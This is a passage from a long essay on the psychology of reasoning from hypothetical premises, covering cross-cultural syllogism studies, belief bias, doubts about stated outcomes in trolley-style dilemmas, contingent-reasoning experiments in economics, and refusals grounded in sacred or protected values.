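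The villagers may also have been wary of the person asking. A commenter on the linguistics blog post *One question, two answers, three interpretations* (Language Log, 2008) suggests that they saw strangers from Moscow asking trick questions, and that the safest reply to authority is to stick to what you have seen, as in court. On that view, the activists did better because they were more willing to cooperate with Russians. This is plausible for the Soviet Union in 1931, but it can't be the whole explanation, because later researchers heard very similar replies in Liberia, the Netherlands and South Africa. These later findings matter because some of the early Russian work hasn't held up. Russian scholars also claimed that illiterate people don't perceive visual illusions, but PsyPost's *Carefully controlled study finds visual illusions are not affected by literacy* reports that this claim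 failed a test in Chennai.

### What school changes

In the 1970s the American psychologists Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole took similar problems to Liberia. Scribner told a villager that all Kpelle men are rice farmers and that Mr Smith is not a rice farmer, then asked whether Mr Smith is a Kpelle man. The villager replied, "If I know him in person, I can answer that question," and declined to answer, having never met Mr Smith. The villager refused to reason from Scribner's premises but used conditional reasoning to explain why.

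Scribner sorted people's explanations by whether they relied on the premises or on experience. Counihan reports that Kpelle villagers relied on the premises in 22% of their explanations, Kpelle students in 75%, and American students in 82%. But the students could read and had been to school, so either could explain the difference. Scribner and Cole found a way to separate the two among the Vai, another Liberian people, who learn their own script outside school. In their first experiment there, whose results Kurvers (2017) lists in *From context to text*, illiterate people gave premise-based answers 27% of the time, people who could read only the Vai script 29%, and people who had been to school 50%.

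Reading alone therefore seems to have done little. Burnett and Medin (2008), in *Reasoning Across Cultures*, note that others still credit literacy, meaning the kind of reading and writing people do at school. A decisive test would need a school that doesn't teach reading.

School may mainly teach people to recognise a certain kind of question. Teachers often ask questions they already know the answer to, and expect an answer drawn from what they have just said. Outside school, someone who asks what colour a bear is usually wants to find out. Kurvers put similar problems to Berber, Somali and Turkish speakers in the Netherlands, mostly in their own languages. In one problem, they were told that all women in Markey are married and that Fatma is not married, then asked whether Fatma lives in Markey. "We have to ask Fatma," one person said. Another saw what was unclear and asked, "Should I give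 my opinion, or react on your words?"

In Kurvers's study, illiterate adults argued from the premises 19% of the time, and adults with about four years of primary school did so 67% of the time. Kindergarten children who couldn't yet read did so 33% of the time. If the illiterate adults lacked some basic mental ability, we would not expect five-year-olds to do better. Adults have more experience to draw on, and the illiterate adults used theirs in 75% of their answers, compared with 39% for the children.

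Kurvers also found that, among the 34 adults who took a non-verbal IQ test, IQ scores had a correlation of 0.39 with scores on the syllogisms, where 1 is a perfect match. Scores on tests of how people think about language itself correlated more strongly, at 0.77, and once Kurvers took those into account, the IQ score no longer helped to predict who would solve the syllogisms. One of the language questions was whether someone could write down the sentence "A baby is very old". Some people said no, because babies aren't old. Answering yes requires seeing that a sentence can be written even if it is false, which is close to seeing that a false premise can be supposed.

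However, not every difficulty was about trust. In a 2007 study that Kurvers describes, Haan showed illiterate people three red boxes with a ping-pong ball in each, closed and hid them, and brought one back. 69% correctly said what was in it. But when Haan told them that all three of Haan's brothers lived in Rotterdam and that Jan was one of the brothers, only 25% could say where Jan lived. One man, Lahcen, objected that he had heard where the brothers lived, but not where Jan lived. He had no reason to doubt such an ordinary fact. This supports Luria's view that listeners can treat spoken premises as separate sentences, even though most of these people could draw a similar inference from boxes they had seen.

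The word "all" may be part of the reason people refuse premises. Counihan interviewed 29 people in a small South African town through a local interpreter whom most of them knew. The six who had never been to school gave premise-based answers to 30% of the problems built on "all" and 50% of those built on "if". For high school graduates, the figures were 73% and 85%. The sample is small, but the direction makes sense. "All the women in Markia are married" sounds like a claim about Markia that a listener might doubt, whereas "if" shows that the speaker is only supposing.

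Schooled people in the town sometimes changed the premises too. Counihan told one high school pupil about a girl who goes to see her boyfriend if she has the taxi fare, and asked what happens if she doesn't have it. The pupil said the girl would borrow the money if she really wanted to see him. The pupil's grandmother was in the room, and Counihan later learned that the two had been arguing heatedly about just this.

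### Henle on declining the task

The American psychologist Mary Henle had noticed educated people doing something similar in 1962. For *On the Relation Between Logic and Thinking*, she gave graduate students arguments embedded in short stories and asked whether the conclusions followed. In one story, a woman says that it is important to talk about things that are on our minds, and that household problems are on our minds, so it is important to talk about them. One student said the conclusion did not follow, because we don't need to talk about what is on our minds unless it worries us. The student had rejected a premise without assessing the inference. Henle called this a failure to accept the logical task, and distinguished it from bad reasoning.

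She was right about that, because a person who hasn't attempted an inference hasn't got it wrong. Her wider claim, as Counihan describes it, is that how people understand the premises and the task can explain every apparent error of reasoning. That is much harder to test, because an ingenious researcher can find an interpretation that excuses almost any answer. Declining the task also doesn't show that a person could have done it. To find out, an experimenter has to make people more willing without making the logic easier.

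### A distant planet

*Reasoning From Unfamiliar Premises* (Dias, Roazzi and Harris, 2005) came close to doing this with 48 adults in Recife, in northeast Brazil. Half were illiterate, and the rest had attended a literacy class for two to three hours a week over two years. The premises were either unknown to them, such as "All leucocytes are white", or contrary to what they knew, such as "All blood is blue".

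Oatley (2011), in *Flights of Imagination*, quotes the two introductions. Half of each group were told that the stories would sound funny and that they should pretend everything in them was true. The other half were told to pretend the stories were about another planet, where everything is different. The problems were the same.

After the ordinary introduction, both groups relied on their own experience. After the introduction that mentioned a planet, both reasoned accurately and justified their conclusions from the premises. One sentence about a planet could not have taught these adults to draw the inference, so they must already have been able to. Only 12 people from each group heard each introduction, and Burnett and Medin note that a gap between the more and less schooled remained. They infer that people don't need schooling to reason from a novel premise, but that schooling, or something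 that goes with it, makes people more ready to do so without special encouragement.

Both groups heard "let's pretend", but that wasn't enough for the people given the ordinary introduction. The experiment doesn't show that they were simply stubborn. Setting the premise on another planet may have made the request clearer, since nobody could mistake it for a question about real blood. Or it may have made the reasoning easier, because what people know about blood on Earth no longer contradicted the premise.

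An earlier study of children suggests that both matter. Hawkins, Pea and colleagues (1984), in *Merds That Laugh Don't Like Mushrooms*, gave 40 children aged four and five a set of 24 yes-or-no problems. Eight were about invented creatures. For example, if every banga is purple, and purple animals always sneeze at people, do bangas sneeze at people? The children got 5.8 of these right on average. Another eight contradicted what the children knew, for instance by implying that birds have wheels, and they got only 1.0 of these right. Guessing would have given them four, so they were consistently answering from what they knew instead of from the premises.

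The order of the problems also mattered. Children who started with the invented creatures averaged 7.5 out of eight on those problems. Over the whole set, they justified an average of 7.6 answers from the premises, while no other group averaged more than 1.8. They seem to have learned from the opening problems what kind of task it was. But even these children averaged only 1.6 correct answers on the contradictory problems, so understanding the task was not enough when a premise contradicted something they were sure of. In *Logical reasoning and fantasy contexts*, Harris and colleagues tried make-believe with five-year-olds in England and Brazil and found that it eliminated the difference between children who had been to school and children who hadn't.

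Researchers now use the same device with adults. *Effects of Depressed Mood on Syllogistic Reasoning* raises the concern that obviously false premises discourage people from trying. Its participants therefore read about a garden where scientists have radically altered the plants' genes and grapes glow in the dark.

### Bloom, Au and Chinese counterfactuals

In the 1970s the American psychologist Alfred Bloom asked people in Hong Kong how they would react if the government made everyone born outside the territory report weekly to the police. Many replied that the government hadn't done so, or wouldn't. Some told him the question was un-Chinese. Bloom suspected that the difficulty came from the language, because English marks a counterfactual with its verbs ("if he had known, he would have..."), while Chinese has no such verb form and relies more on context.

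In *The Linguistic Shaping of Thought* (1981), Bloom tested the idea with a passage about Bier, an eighteenth-century European philosopher who couldn't read Chinese. The passage described what Bier would have discovered and written if he had been able to. Bloom then asked readers whether Bier had actually done these things. Nearly all the American readers said no, compared with a much smaller share of readers in Taiwan.

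In *Chinese and English Counterfactuals* (1983), the psychologist Terry Au replied that Bloom's Chinese was unidiomatic. She gave bilingual students in Hong Kong more natural versions, along with a new story, and they had little difficulty in either language. On one story, they did better in Chinese than in English when the English version was clumsy. Students who knew very little English also did well, which counted against Bloom's suggestion that bilinguals had picked up counterfactual thinking from English.

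Later work found a smaller effect. In 2005 Yeh and Gentner found that Chinese speakers did as well as English speakers when general knowledge made it obvious that a premise was false, but worse when they had to work this out from the wording. Readers who fail to recognise a counterfactual will read the story of Bier as history. That difficulty doesn't explain the replies that prompted Bloom's research, because the people in Hong Kong who gave them knew that no such law existed. Many residents had come from mainland China, and a question about registering them with the police may not have felt very hypothetical.

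### Belief bias and decoupling

University students accept this sort of task readily, but their beliefs still interfere. *Intuitive Logic Revisited* gives an example with a nonsense word: if no ice cream is a von, and some vons are hot, does it follow that some ice cream isn't hot? People tend to say yes, because they know ice cream isn't hot. But the conclusion doesn't follow, because the premises could also be true if all ice cream were hot and vons were some other hot thing. Psychologists call this tendency belief bias.

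The classic experiments are by Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard, who in 1983 asked students whether conclusions followed from premises. The students accepted them at these rates, averaged over three experiments:

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion follows | 89% | 56% |
| Conclusion does not follow | 71% | 10% |

Logic did influence them, since they accepted more valid arguments than invalid ones whether or not the conclusion was believable. But they accepted more invalid arguments with believable conclusions than valid ones with unbelievable conclusions. More recently, *Is clinical, musculoskeletal pain associated with poorer logical reasoning?* reported a similar pattern. Its participants were right 99% of the time when logic and belief agreed and 55% when they conflicted.

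The task requires what the Canadian psychologist Keith Stanovich calls decoupling, which means keeping a supposition apart from one's beliefs for long enough to work out what follows from it. He took the idea from research on pretend play. A child who uses a banana as a telephone has to keep the game from changing what she believes about bananas. Adults do the same when they reason from a false premise, which takes effort because their actual beliefs keep coming to mind.

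People with higher test scores do this better on average. Stanovich and his colleague Richard West reported in 1998 that students' performance on syllogisms with misleading conclusions correlated at a little under 0.5 with their scores on the SAT, the American college admissions test, so SAT scores accounted for less than a quarter of the variation between students. A questionnaire about open-minded thinking also predicted performance, though less strongly. *How does reasoning influence intentionality attribution in the case of side effects?* likewise links success on such problems to both reasoning ability and reflective thinking. Stanovich therefore separates the capacity to decouple from the inclination to do it, since someone may be quite able to decouple but rarely do so.

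Schooling complicates these correlations. Decoupling draws on executive function, the skills of holding information in mind and overriding habits. *The cultural construction of "executive function"* (2025) compared children in Britain and Bolivia with schooled and unschooled children from Kunene, in southern Africa. The results suggest that standard tests of executive function measure skills specific to certain cultures rather than a universal feature of the mind. If so, years in a classroom may partly explain both high scores on ability tests and ease with odd premises.

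*A Curious Belief-Bias Effect* proposes that people find it easier to set aside what they know and follow the logic when a premise is clearly false. If so, a premise that someone half believes would cause more trouble than an absurd one about glowing grapes.

### Flynn and the breakfast question

Average IQ scores rose greatly over the twentieth century, a trend named after the political scientist James Flynn. In *What Is Intelligence?* (2007), in passages quoted on Language Log, Flynn argued that people had become used to classifying things abstractly and taking hypothetical questions seriously, and he used Luria's interviews to show how people had thought before. Scores on general knowledge and arithmetic rose only modestly, while the large gains came on questions such as what dogs and rabbits have in common. The answer that earns marks is that both are mammals, but Flynn thought a nineteenth-century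 American would have said that you use dogs to hunt rabbits.

Flynn didn't think earlier generations were stupid. He wrote that Luria's peasants were "entirely correct", since logic alone can't establish a fact about bears. In a 2013 talk he described asking his father, who was born in 1885 and had some racial prejudices, how he would feel if he woke up black one morning. His father called it the dumbest thing Flynn had ever said, and asked if he knew anyone that had ever happened to.

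The rise in scores is well established, but Flynn's explanation of it is less secure. Classifying dogs and rabbits as mammals doesn't require supposing anything, and nobody in 1900 gave a representative sample of people hypothetical questions that we could repeat today. In the story about Flynn's father, he may have understood the question very well and disliked the conclusion it was leading to.

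A cruder claim circulates on the internet about the question "How would you have felt if you hadn't eaten breakfast this morning?" A person with a low IQ will supposedly answer, "But I did eat breakfast," and be unable to get any further. The claim often comes with an anonymous story about a researcher testing prisoners, and sometimes with an IQ cut-off, such as 90.

No study supports judging a person's intelligence by one refusal of a hypothetical. The research on belief bias finds only a moderate correlation across many people and many problems, which is not enough to diagnose one person from one reply. The claim also fits badly with evidence that four-year-olds can reason about purple bangas and illiterate adults in Recife could reason about blue blood on another planet. Someone who says "But I did eat breakfast" may think the questioner has made a mistake, or may wonder what the question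 is for, like a villager questioned by a visitor from Moscow. Before drawing conclusions about their intelligence, one could ask, "Suppose you skip breakfast tomorrow. How will you feel by noon?"

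## Errors made by people who accept the premise

A person who agrees to suppose that she skips breakfast tomorrow might say she'll feel fine by noon because she is picturing a morning on which she buys a pastry at ten. She has answered a different question, perhaps without noticing. Experiments with willing participants have found several mistakes like this. They can look like refusals to the questioner, but telling someone to stop fighting the hypothetical won't help if she thinks she has accepted it.

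### Doubting the stated outcome

Moral dilemmas usually state their outcomes as certain. If you push the man off the footbridge, the trolley will stop, and if you don't, five people will die. In *Intuitive Probabilities and the Limitation of Moral Imagination*, Ryazanov, Knutzen and colleagues (2018) tested whether readers accept these outcomes. Across seven studies with 968 people, readers replaced the stated outcomes with their own estimates, even when told explicitly what an action would lead to, and those estimates affected what they thought was right. This is premise substitution, which is closely related to belief bias.

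Shou and Song (2017), in *Decisions in moral dilemmas*, measured how large the doubts are. In the larger of their two studies, 401 people each read one of two stories. In one, you are driving a truck near a cliff when a car with five people inside stops in front of you, and you can either hit it or swerve into a passer-by. In the other, a gangster will shoot five hostages unless you push an innocent man off a cliff. Shou and Song spelled out the results of each choice, including that if you kill the one person, "the five people will not die", and then asked how likely that was. Their statistical model implies average answers of about 74% for swerving the truck and 40% for pushing the man.

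The 40% is understandable, since few people would trust a gangster to keep a bargain, but it changes what the dilemma measures. Among people who made their choice before estimating anything, 70% thought it morally better to kill the passer-by with the truck, and only 39% thought it better to push James. Researchers often take reluctance to push as a sign that people are following a moral rule against killing. But someone who thinks a push has only a one in ten chance of saving five people expects it to save half a life on average and end one, so she could refuse to push simply by counting lives.

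People probably don't choose first and then adjust their estimates to justify the choice. Shou and Song tested this by asking some participants for estimates before the choice and giving others a third option in which nobody dies. About nine in ten of those offered the third option took it, so they had no killing to justify, yet their estimates were much the same as everyone else's. These results don't prove that the doubts caused the choices, because people who find a push repugnant might also be more pessimistic about whether it would work.

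In *Impact of uncertainty and ambiguous outcome phrasing on moral decision-making* (2020), Shou, Olney and colleagues found similar doubts when they gave 84 people 18 dilemmas that psychologists commonly use and told them what "will" happen after each choice. People treated it as certain that killing one person would save the five in only 14% of answers, and that the one would die in 38%. On average, they put the five's chance of survival at 68.5% if they pushed the man off the footbridge and 83.6% if they diverted the trolley with a switch. People who were more confident of saving the five were more willing to kill. But people were still less willing to kill at close quarters after the researchers took these estimates into account, so doubt explains only part of the difference between responses to the footbridge and the switch.

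Some of the doubt comes from the word "will", which people also use for confident predictions that may turn out wrong, such as that a train will arrive at six. Shou and colleagues therefore ran a second study with 272 people, in which half read that an outcome "will" happen and half read that it had a "100% chance". The share who favoured killing was higher with "100%" in all seven dilemmas for which they give figures. It was 43% compared with 36% for the footbridge, and 81% compared with 71% for a case about a lifeboat. They didn't ask people in this study for probabilities, so we can't tell whether "100%" removed the doubts or only reduced them. Even with "100%", more than half wouldn't push the man off the footbridge, presumably including some who accepted that it would work but thought it wrong.

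*Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, calls it an open question whether participants agree with the premise of certainty. The studies above suggest that many don't. But participants do take in some of the premise, including its numbers. *Trolley Problems Reimagined*, by Nelkin, McKenzie and colleagues, describes an experiment about a plan that will "certainly" kill some people and save others. Most participants were confident that nobody should kill 99 people to save 100, but they were about evenly split on killing one to save two, and most were confident that someone should kill one to save 100. In later experiments, the researchers stated the chance of a death as a percentage, which leaves readers less to fill in.

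In 1974, Robert Nozick described an experience machine that would give you any experiences you liked for the rest of your life, and you would believe they were real. He expected people to turn it down, and many philosophers have concluded that we care about more than how our lives feel from the inside. But the philosopher Dan Weijers found that some people turn it down because they doubt the machine would work. That is a sensible worry about a real machine, but it doesn't show whether these people value anything besides experience.

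None of these studies used an economic premise, but the same slip would also distort a forecast. The forecaster in the earlier example thought there was a 70% chance of high unemployment if AI could do most office work by 2030, and a 10% chance if it couldn't. Suppose someone asks her to assume that it can, but without noticing she gives it only a 50% chance. She will answer 40%, halfway between the two figures. A listener couldn't distinguish this from the answer of someone who fully accepted the premise but expected milder effects.

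### Hearing "if" as "and"

A bag holds seven chips: three black squares, one white square, two black circles and one white circle. You draw one at random. How likely is it that if the chip is square, it is black? Three of the four squares are black, so the answer is 3/4. But some people answer 3/7, which is the probability that the chip is both square and black, not the probability that it is black supposing it is square.

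Nakamura, Shao and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Conditionals in the East*, gave this problem to 372 students in China and Japan, repeating an earlier French experiment. In the French experiment, more than 60% of participants gave the conditional probability, and about 15% gave the probability of "A and C". The French researchers found no sign that anyone read the sentence as the material conditional of textbook logic, which would make the answer 6/7.

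People probably answer 3/7 because it takes less work. You only have to count the black squares and divide by the number of chips, whereas for 3/4 you first have to ignore the circles. Two other findings fit this explanation. People give the "A and C" answer less often as they get used to this sort of problem, and those who give the conditional probability tend to score higher on tests of cognitive ability.

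The Chinese and Japanese students agreed with the French that drawing a round chip makes the sentence neither true nor false, but they were more inclined to count all the chips when working out a probability, especially when the sentence was a bet. In that version, Ms X bets 100 yen that if the chip is square, it is black, and nobody wins if the chip is round. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that people in East Asia may think more holistically and so include the round chips. The answers about the bet may have a simpler explanation. The question was how likely Ms X is to win, and she wins only if the chip is both square and black, which happens 3/7 of the time. Nakamura and colleagues use the same figure to calculate what her bet is worth on average. Students who answered 3/7 may therefore have understood "if" correctly.

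The "A and C" reading also seems confined to artificial problems of this kind. Nakamura and colleagues report that it doesn't appear when researchers ask about everyday conditionals, such as "If global warming continues, then Hamburg will be flooded". People have some idea of how warming causes floods, so they can suppose the warming and think about what comes next without counting anything. In the unemployment example, reading "if" as "and" would turn a forecast of 70% into one of 14%. No study shows that people do this when they argue about AI or any other policy, and the Hamburg result is a reason to doubt that they do.

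### Not working through each case

In 1992 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir asked students to imagine that they had just taken a hard exam and been offered a very cheap holiday in Hawaii. They could buy it, turn it down, or pay $5 to keep the offer open a little longer. Of the students told to imagine that they had passed, 54% chose to buy the holiday, as did 57% of those told to imagine that they had failed. Among those told to imagine that they wouldn't get the result until the next day, only 32% chose to buy it, and 61% chose to pay the $5.

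Tversky and Shafir described a "disjunction effect", in which people may want the same thing whether or not an event has happened, but choose something else while they don't know. They suggested that a student who has passed an exam wants a holiday to celebrate and one who has failed wants it for consolation, while a student still waiting for the result has neither reason to go. She could work out that she'll have one reason or the other once she gets her result, but she would have to think through both cases in advance.

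Different students answered each version, so these figures can't show that any one student was inconsistent. Someone who would go to Hawaii only if she passed has a good reason to spend $5. In 2021 Ignazio Ziano and colleagues repeated the experiment with 890 people, some of whom saw only one version while others saw them all. They replicated the holiday result but not a similar result about gambling.

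It is hard to call anyone's choice of holiday wrong, so economists have turned to problems that have a best answer. Niederle and Vespa (2023) work through one in *Cognitive Limitations*. You have to decide how much to offer for a company that is equally likely to be worth 20 or 120 to its owner. The owner knows which, and will accept any offer that is at least as high as that value. You don't know which, but you would run the company better, so it would be worth one and a half times as much to you.

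There is no point in offering anything except 20 or 120, because any other price either buys nothing or pays more than it has to. The possible profits are as follows:

| | Company is worth 20 | Company is worth 120 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer 20 | 10 | 0 (no sale) | 5 |
| Offer 120 | −90 | 60 | −15 |

Unless you love taking risks, you should offer 20. Many people offer 120 or some price in between.

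People could be going wrong because they have two values to think about, or because they don't know which value is the real one. Martínez-Marquina, Niederle and Vespa (2019), in *Failures in Contingent Reasoning*, separated these explanations. They gave one group the problem as above. In a second group, both companies existed, and each person made a single offer to both owners. An offer of 20 would buy the cheap company and earn 10, while an offer of 120 would buy both companies and lose 30. The sums were the same as before, and the researchers adjusted the payments to match the stakes, but nothing was uncertain. A third group made offers for one company whose value they knew.

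The researchers counted people as getting the two-value problem right only if they offered the low value in each of the last five rounds of this kind, and then switched to the high value in five new rounds where that was the better offer. Someone who simply liked to bid low would fail the new rounds. When the values are 50 and 54, for example, an offer of 54 earns 21 or 27 depending on the company, while an offer of 50 earns 25 or nothing.

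When people dealt with one company of known value, 62.6% consistently made the best offer. The share was 41.5% when there were two companies and both were real, and 19.7% when only one was real and people didn't know which. Of the gap of about 43 percentage points between the easiest and hardest versions, having two values to consider accounts for about 21 and uncertainty for about 22.

A taste for risk doesn't explain the result. Martínez-Marquina and colleagues also let people choose between gambles with the same payoffs as the two offers, and about seven in ten never picked the risky one. Controlling for these choices barely changed the effect of uncertainty. The effect also appeared in a second sample of people who had first practised on single companies, where 27.8% met the standard under uncertainty and 47.2% did when both companies were real.

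The size of the effect depends on how one counts. The *Online Appendices for "Failures in Contingent Reasoning"* report results for single offers instead of people's behaviour over many rounds. In the first 20 rounds, 42.7% of offers were exactly the low value under uncertainty, compared with 53.9% when both companies were real. That gap is half the size of the one found by comparing people's behaviour over many rounds. Even with both companies real, most people fell short of the strict standard, so uncertainty is far from the only difficulty.

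The researchers also asked participants to write advice for someone facing the same problem. When both companies were real, 52.5% mentioned all four outcomes in the table, compared with 26.6% when only one was. Niederle and Vespa add that people who offered 120 tended to write about the possible gain of 60 and largely ignored the possible loss of 90. They seem to have imagined only buying the good company.

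### Picturing a case that hasn't happened

Unlike the company problem, where you need to keep both cases in mind, some problems require you to notice that only one case matters. Niederle and Vespa describe a jar with seven red balls and three blue ones. The experimenter draws one ball without showing it to you. You and two computers then vote on its colour, and you win a prize if the majority is right. One computer always votes red, and the other knows the colour and votes for it.

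Most people vote red because most of the balls are red. But if the ball is red, both computers vote red, and your vote can't change the result. It can change the result only when the computers disagree, which happens only when the ball is blue. The correct vote is therefore blue, and about 15% of people choose it.

Most people can follow this reasoning once the case is in front of them. In a version where people saw the computers' votes before casting their own, about three-quarters voted correctly when the computers had split. Yet when the same people went back to voting without seeing the other votes, only about 20% voted correctly. They had faced split votes many times but still didn't imagine one when deciding how to vote.

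People make fewer of these errors when they are asked to choose specifically for the situation in which their choice matters. Esponda and Vespa (2023) tested this in *Contingent Thinking and the Sure-Thing Principle* with 1,164 people on five problems, including a vote, an auction and several choices between gambles. In the usual version, people made one choice for the whole problem. In the other version, the researchers told them what they would receive if their choice made no difference, then asked them to choose on the assumption that it did. This gave them no new information about the outcome before they chose. In the voting problem, the share of correct answers rose from 15% in the usual version to 54% in the other.

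In four of the five problems, the new wording cut departures from the standard theory of rational choice by about half. In the other, a choice between gambles known as the common-consequence Allais problem, about as many people became inconsistent as became consistent. Even in the vote, 46% still got it wrong.

Esponda and Vespa then tested a weaker version of the wording on two of the problems. They told people that the choice mattered only in certain cases, but didn't ask them to imagine being in one. This produced no statistically significant improvement. Even when people know which case matters, they apparently still need a prompt to imagine themselves in it. Esponda and Vespa think people who don't do this unprompted are more likely unable than unwilling, though they admit that the question isn't settled. Some people may be able to do it but find it too much effort.

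People also seem to learn less from a fact they are supposing than from one they have seen. In *Contingent Belief Updating*, Aina, Amelio and Brütt (2024) told participants that a computer had picked one of two bags at random and drawn a ball from it. If bag A has 60 blue balls and 20 orange ones, bag B has 20 blue and 60 orange, and the ball is blue, there is a 75% chance that it came from bag A. This is true whether you have seen a blue ball or are only supposing that you will.

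In the experiment, though, whether people saw the ball or only imagined its colour made a large difference. Some people saw the ball and then gave their estimate. Others had to say what they would think if the ball were a particular colour. The second group's answers stayed too close to 50%, and their average error was more than 50% larger than that of the first group. Most of the academic economists whom Aina and colleagues surveyed had expected thinking about the possible colours in advance to reduce people's errors or make no difference.

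A third group considered both colours side by side. This cancelled out the extra error only when the two bags were mirror images, as in the example above. If bag B instead had 40 balls of each colour, a blue ball would raise the chance of bag A to only 60%, while an orange one would lower it to 33%. People tended to miss this kind of imbalance and answer as if the colours were equally informative.

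Coloured balls are much simpler than an economy, and nobody can calculate the right answer to a question about AI and wages. But if the same thing happens with such questions, people will tend to understate how much a hypothetical development would change their minds. An economist who says her forecast for office jobs would barely change if AI could do most office work by 2030 might change it much more if she saw that happen. Her answer could sound like a refusal to accept the premise, even though she has done her best to suppose it.

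### Wording the question to prevent slips

Someone who wants to know how capable AI would affect employment could therefore ask, "Take it as 100% certain that AI can do most office work by 2030. In that case only, how likely is it that unemployment passes 10%?" This wording avoids the ambiguity of "will" and directs the listener to the case that matters. The questioner should then ask about the case in which AI can't do the work, since people who don't know which case is real often think about only one. The experiments tested these changes on trolleys, companies and jars of balls, so we can only guess how much they would help with questions about AI.

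It also makes sense to ask what the other person was picturing. Someone who was picturing AI that only helps office workers can answer again once he sees the mix-up. If the person says he understood the question and still won't discuss it, his refusal isn't a misunderstanding, and rephrasing the question is unlikely to change his mind.

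## Premises refused on moral or political grounds

Some people understand a hypothetical but refuse to reason from it because the premise offends them or they dislike the conclusion it leads to. They might reason easily about a father who abandons his family, but object when the father is Joseph and the child is Jesus. Psychologists have run a very similar experiment.

### Counterfactuals about the life of Jesus

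Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, asked 225 students to judge what-ifs. Some students read statements about the Gospels. One was that if Joseph had not believed the angel's message about Mary's pregnancy, Jesus would have grown up without a father's influence and had a very different personality. Another was that if Pilate had kept to his first opinion that Jesus had done nothing wrong, Jesus would not have died on the cross. Other students read statements that applied the same reasoning to ordinary people, for instance that a typical adult whose father left early would have turned out differently if the father had stayed.

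For each claim, students first said how easy it was to imagine the premise being true. They then had to assume it "just for sake of argument", putting their own views aside, and say how easily the consequence followed. The second question is close to the Ramsey test.

The students had also filled in a questionnaire on Christian fundamentalism, which asked, for example, whether the New Testament is the inspired word of God. High scorers resisted the Biblical what-ifs most, averaging 7.4 on a nine-point scale, compared with 5.4 for middling scorers. They were also the angriest at an imaginary author who endorsed the claims. But fundamentalism made no difference to how students reacted to the statements about ordinary people, so the high scorers had no general difficulty with this kind of reasoning.

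Tetlock and colleagues combined the answers to the two questions into one score, because students who rejected a premise tended to reject the inference too. We therefore can't tell from the score how many of them refused to suppose the premise. Some may have supposed it and reached an unexpected answer. One fundamentalist wrote that God had not "left the success of the mission to depend on chance". Someone who believes this can consistently say both that Joseph would never have doubted the angel and that, if he had, God would have made sure Jesus turned out the same. The anger is harder to explain this way.

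The students also said whether they planned to support religious causes more or less than in the previous year. Fundamentalists who had read the Biblical what-ifs planned the largest increase. Tetlock and colleagues call this moral cleansing, and argue that merely considering a forbidden thought can make people feel contaminated, even if they reject it. Condemning the author first did not reduce the effect. But the comparison group had read nothing about religion, so some of the increase may have come from being reminded of Jesus.

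### Trade-offs that people won't consider

Tetlock and colleagues describe a sacred value as one that a community treats as infinitely important, so that even comparing it with ordinary goods is wrong. In one of their experiments, 228 people read about Robert, a hospital director. He could spend $1,000,000 on a liver transplant for Johnny, a five-year-old boy, or use the money for other things the hospital needed. People's average outrage at Robert, on a scale from 1 to 7, depended on how long he took as well as what he chose:

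| | Robert decided quickly | Robert thought for a long time |
|---|---|---|
| He saved Johnny | 1.51 | 3.43 |
| He kept the money for the hospital | 5.14 | 5.71 |

People thought worse of Robert for hesitating, even when he went on to save the boy. When he had one liver for two dying children, they preferred him to deliberate, and their outrage averaged 3.18 if he did and 4.37 if he decided quickly. A public official who is asked what a child's life is worth therefore has a reason to refuse the question at once, whatever she privately thinks.

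What counts as forbidden varies with politics. In another experiment, Tetlock and colleagues recruited 127 students from campus political groups and asked them about buying and selling things like votes, body organs and the right to adopt an orphan. These trades provoked much more outrage than paying a cleaner or buying a house (4.48 compared with 2.68), but libertarians hardly minded them. Liberals and conservatives were also more willing to campaign against auctions of adoption rights just after reading the list of trades. Liberals' average willingness was 4.35 out of 7 before reading it and 5.68 after.

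Liberals also had a forbidden topic. Participants playing insurance agents set a price for insuring a house in a neighbourhood with a high risk of fire, and then learned that most people in the high-risk areas were Black. Of 52 participants with liberal views on race, 27 lowered their price, compared with two of 48 conservatives. In a similar experiment about an insurance executive, liberals were no more likely than others to dispute the statistics, but they said that the company shouldn't use them even if they were true. Refusing this way is more candid than denying the premise, because the other person learns exactly what the objection is.

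Tetlock (2003) reports in *Thinking the unthinkable* that people often go along with a taboo trade-off once someone redescribes it as routine or tragic. For example, Robert might say that the $1,000,000 would pay for equipment that saves several other children, which turns a choice between a life and money into a choice between lives.

### Experts and near misses

Specialists do something similar with premises that threaten their theories. In 1998 Tetlock published *Close-Call Counterfactuals and Belief-System Defenses*, a study of professional observers of world politics. A close-call counterfactual is a claim that history nearly went another way. The experts tended to reject such claims when accepting them would undermine their preferred explanations of the past. For example, someone who credits nuclear deterrence with keeping the peace during the Cold War has a motive to deny that the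 Cuban missile crisis almost ended in nuclear war.

Tetlock then found that experts whose forecasts had failed welcomed the idea that the outcome they predicted had almost happened. An expert who had predicted that the Communist Party would keep power in the Soviet Union could say that the hardliners' coup of 1991 nearly succeeded. The study's subtitle sums up the two defences as "I Was Not Almost Wrong But I Was Almost Right".

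Both tendencies were stronger in experts who scored high on a measure that combined a preference for simplicity with what psychologists call need for closure, the wish to settle a question with a definite answer. Such experts are uncomfortable with a near miss when it reopens a question they had settled, but find it much more welcome when it saves them from changing their mind.

Rejecting a close call can be reasonable. A good theory of deterrence would be a reason to think that Kennedy and Khrushchev were further from war than they seemed, and Tetlock accepted that the same behaviour could be seen as rigid or principled. But the quality of a theory doesn't explain why its supporters become much more willing to see near misses when their own predictions fail.

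### Testing protected values

The psychologists Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca studied refusals to trade under the name "protected values", meaning values that their holders say may not be traded for anything else. In *Protected Values* (1997), they proposed that such values are absolute rules about actions, regardless of their consequences. If so, people should care little about quantity, and think destroying a small forest is about as bad as destroying a large one. They should also feel responsible for their own part even when it changes nothing, and so might refuse to buy logging company shares that somebody else will buy anyway. Lim and Baron found these features among students in Malaysia, Singapore and the United States.

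Baron and Spranca also expected people who face such a trade-off to get angry, or to tell themselves that it isn't necessary. The second response is a denial of the premise. Someone told that a dam would supply a poor region with electricity but wipe out a species of fish may insist there must be another way to get the electricity.

In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, Baron and Leshner (2000) tested how firm these values are. They read 50 students a list of 13 actions, such as cutting down all the trees in an old-growth forest or electing a politician who had made racist comments. In 57% of their answers, students said the action was never acceptable, however great the benefits. The researchers then asked them to try to think of benefits that would make it acceptable. The students could do this for about half of the values they had called absolute, but changed their minds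 about only 10% of them.

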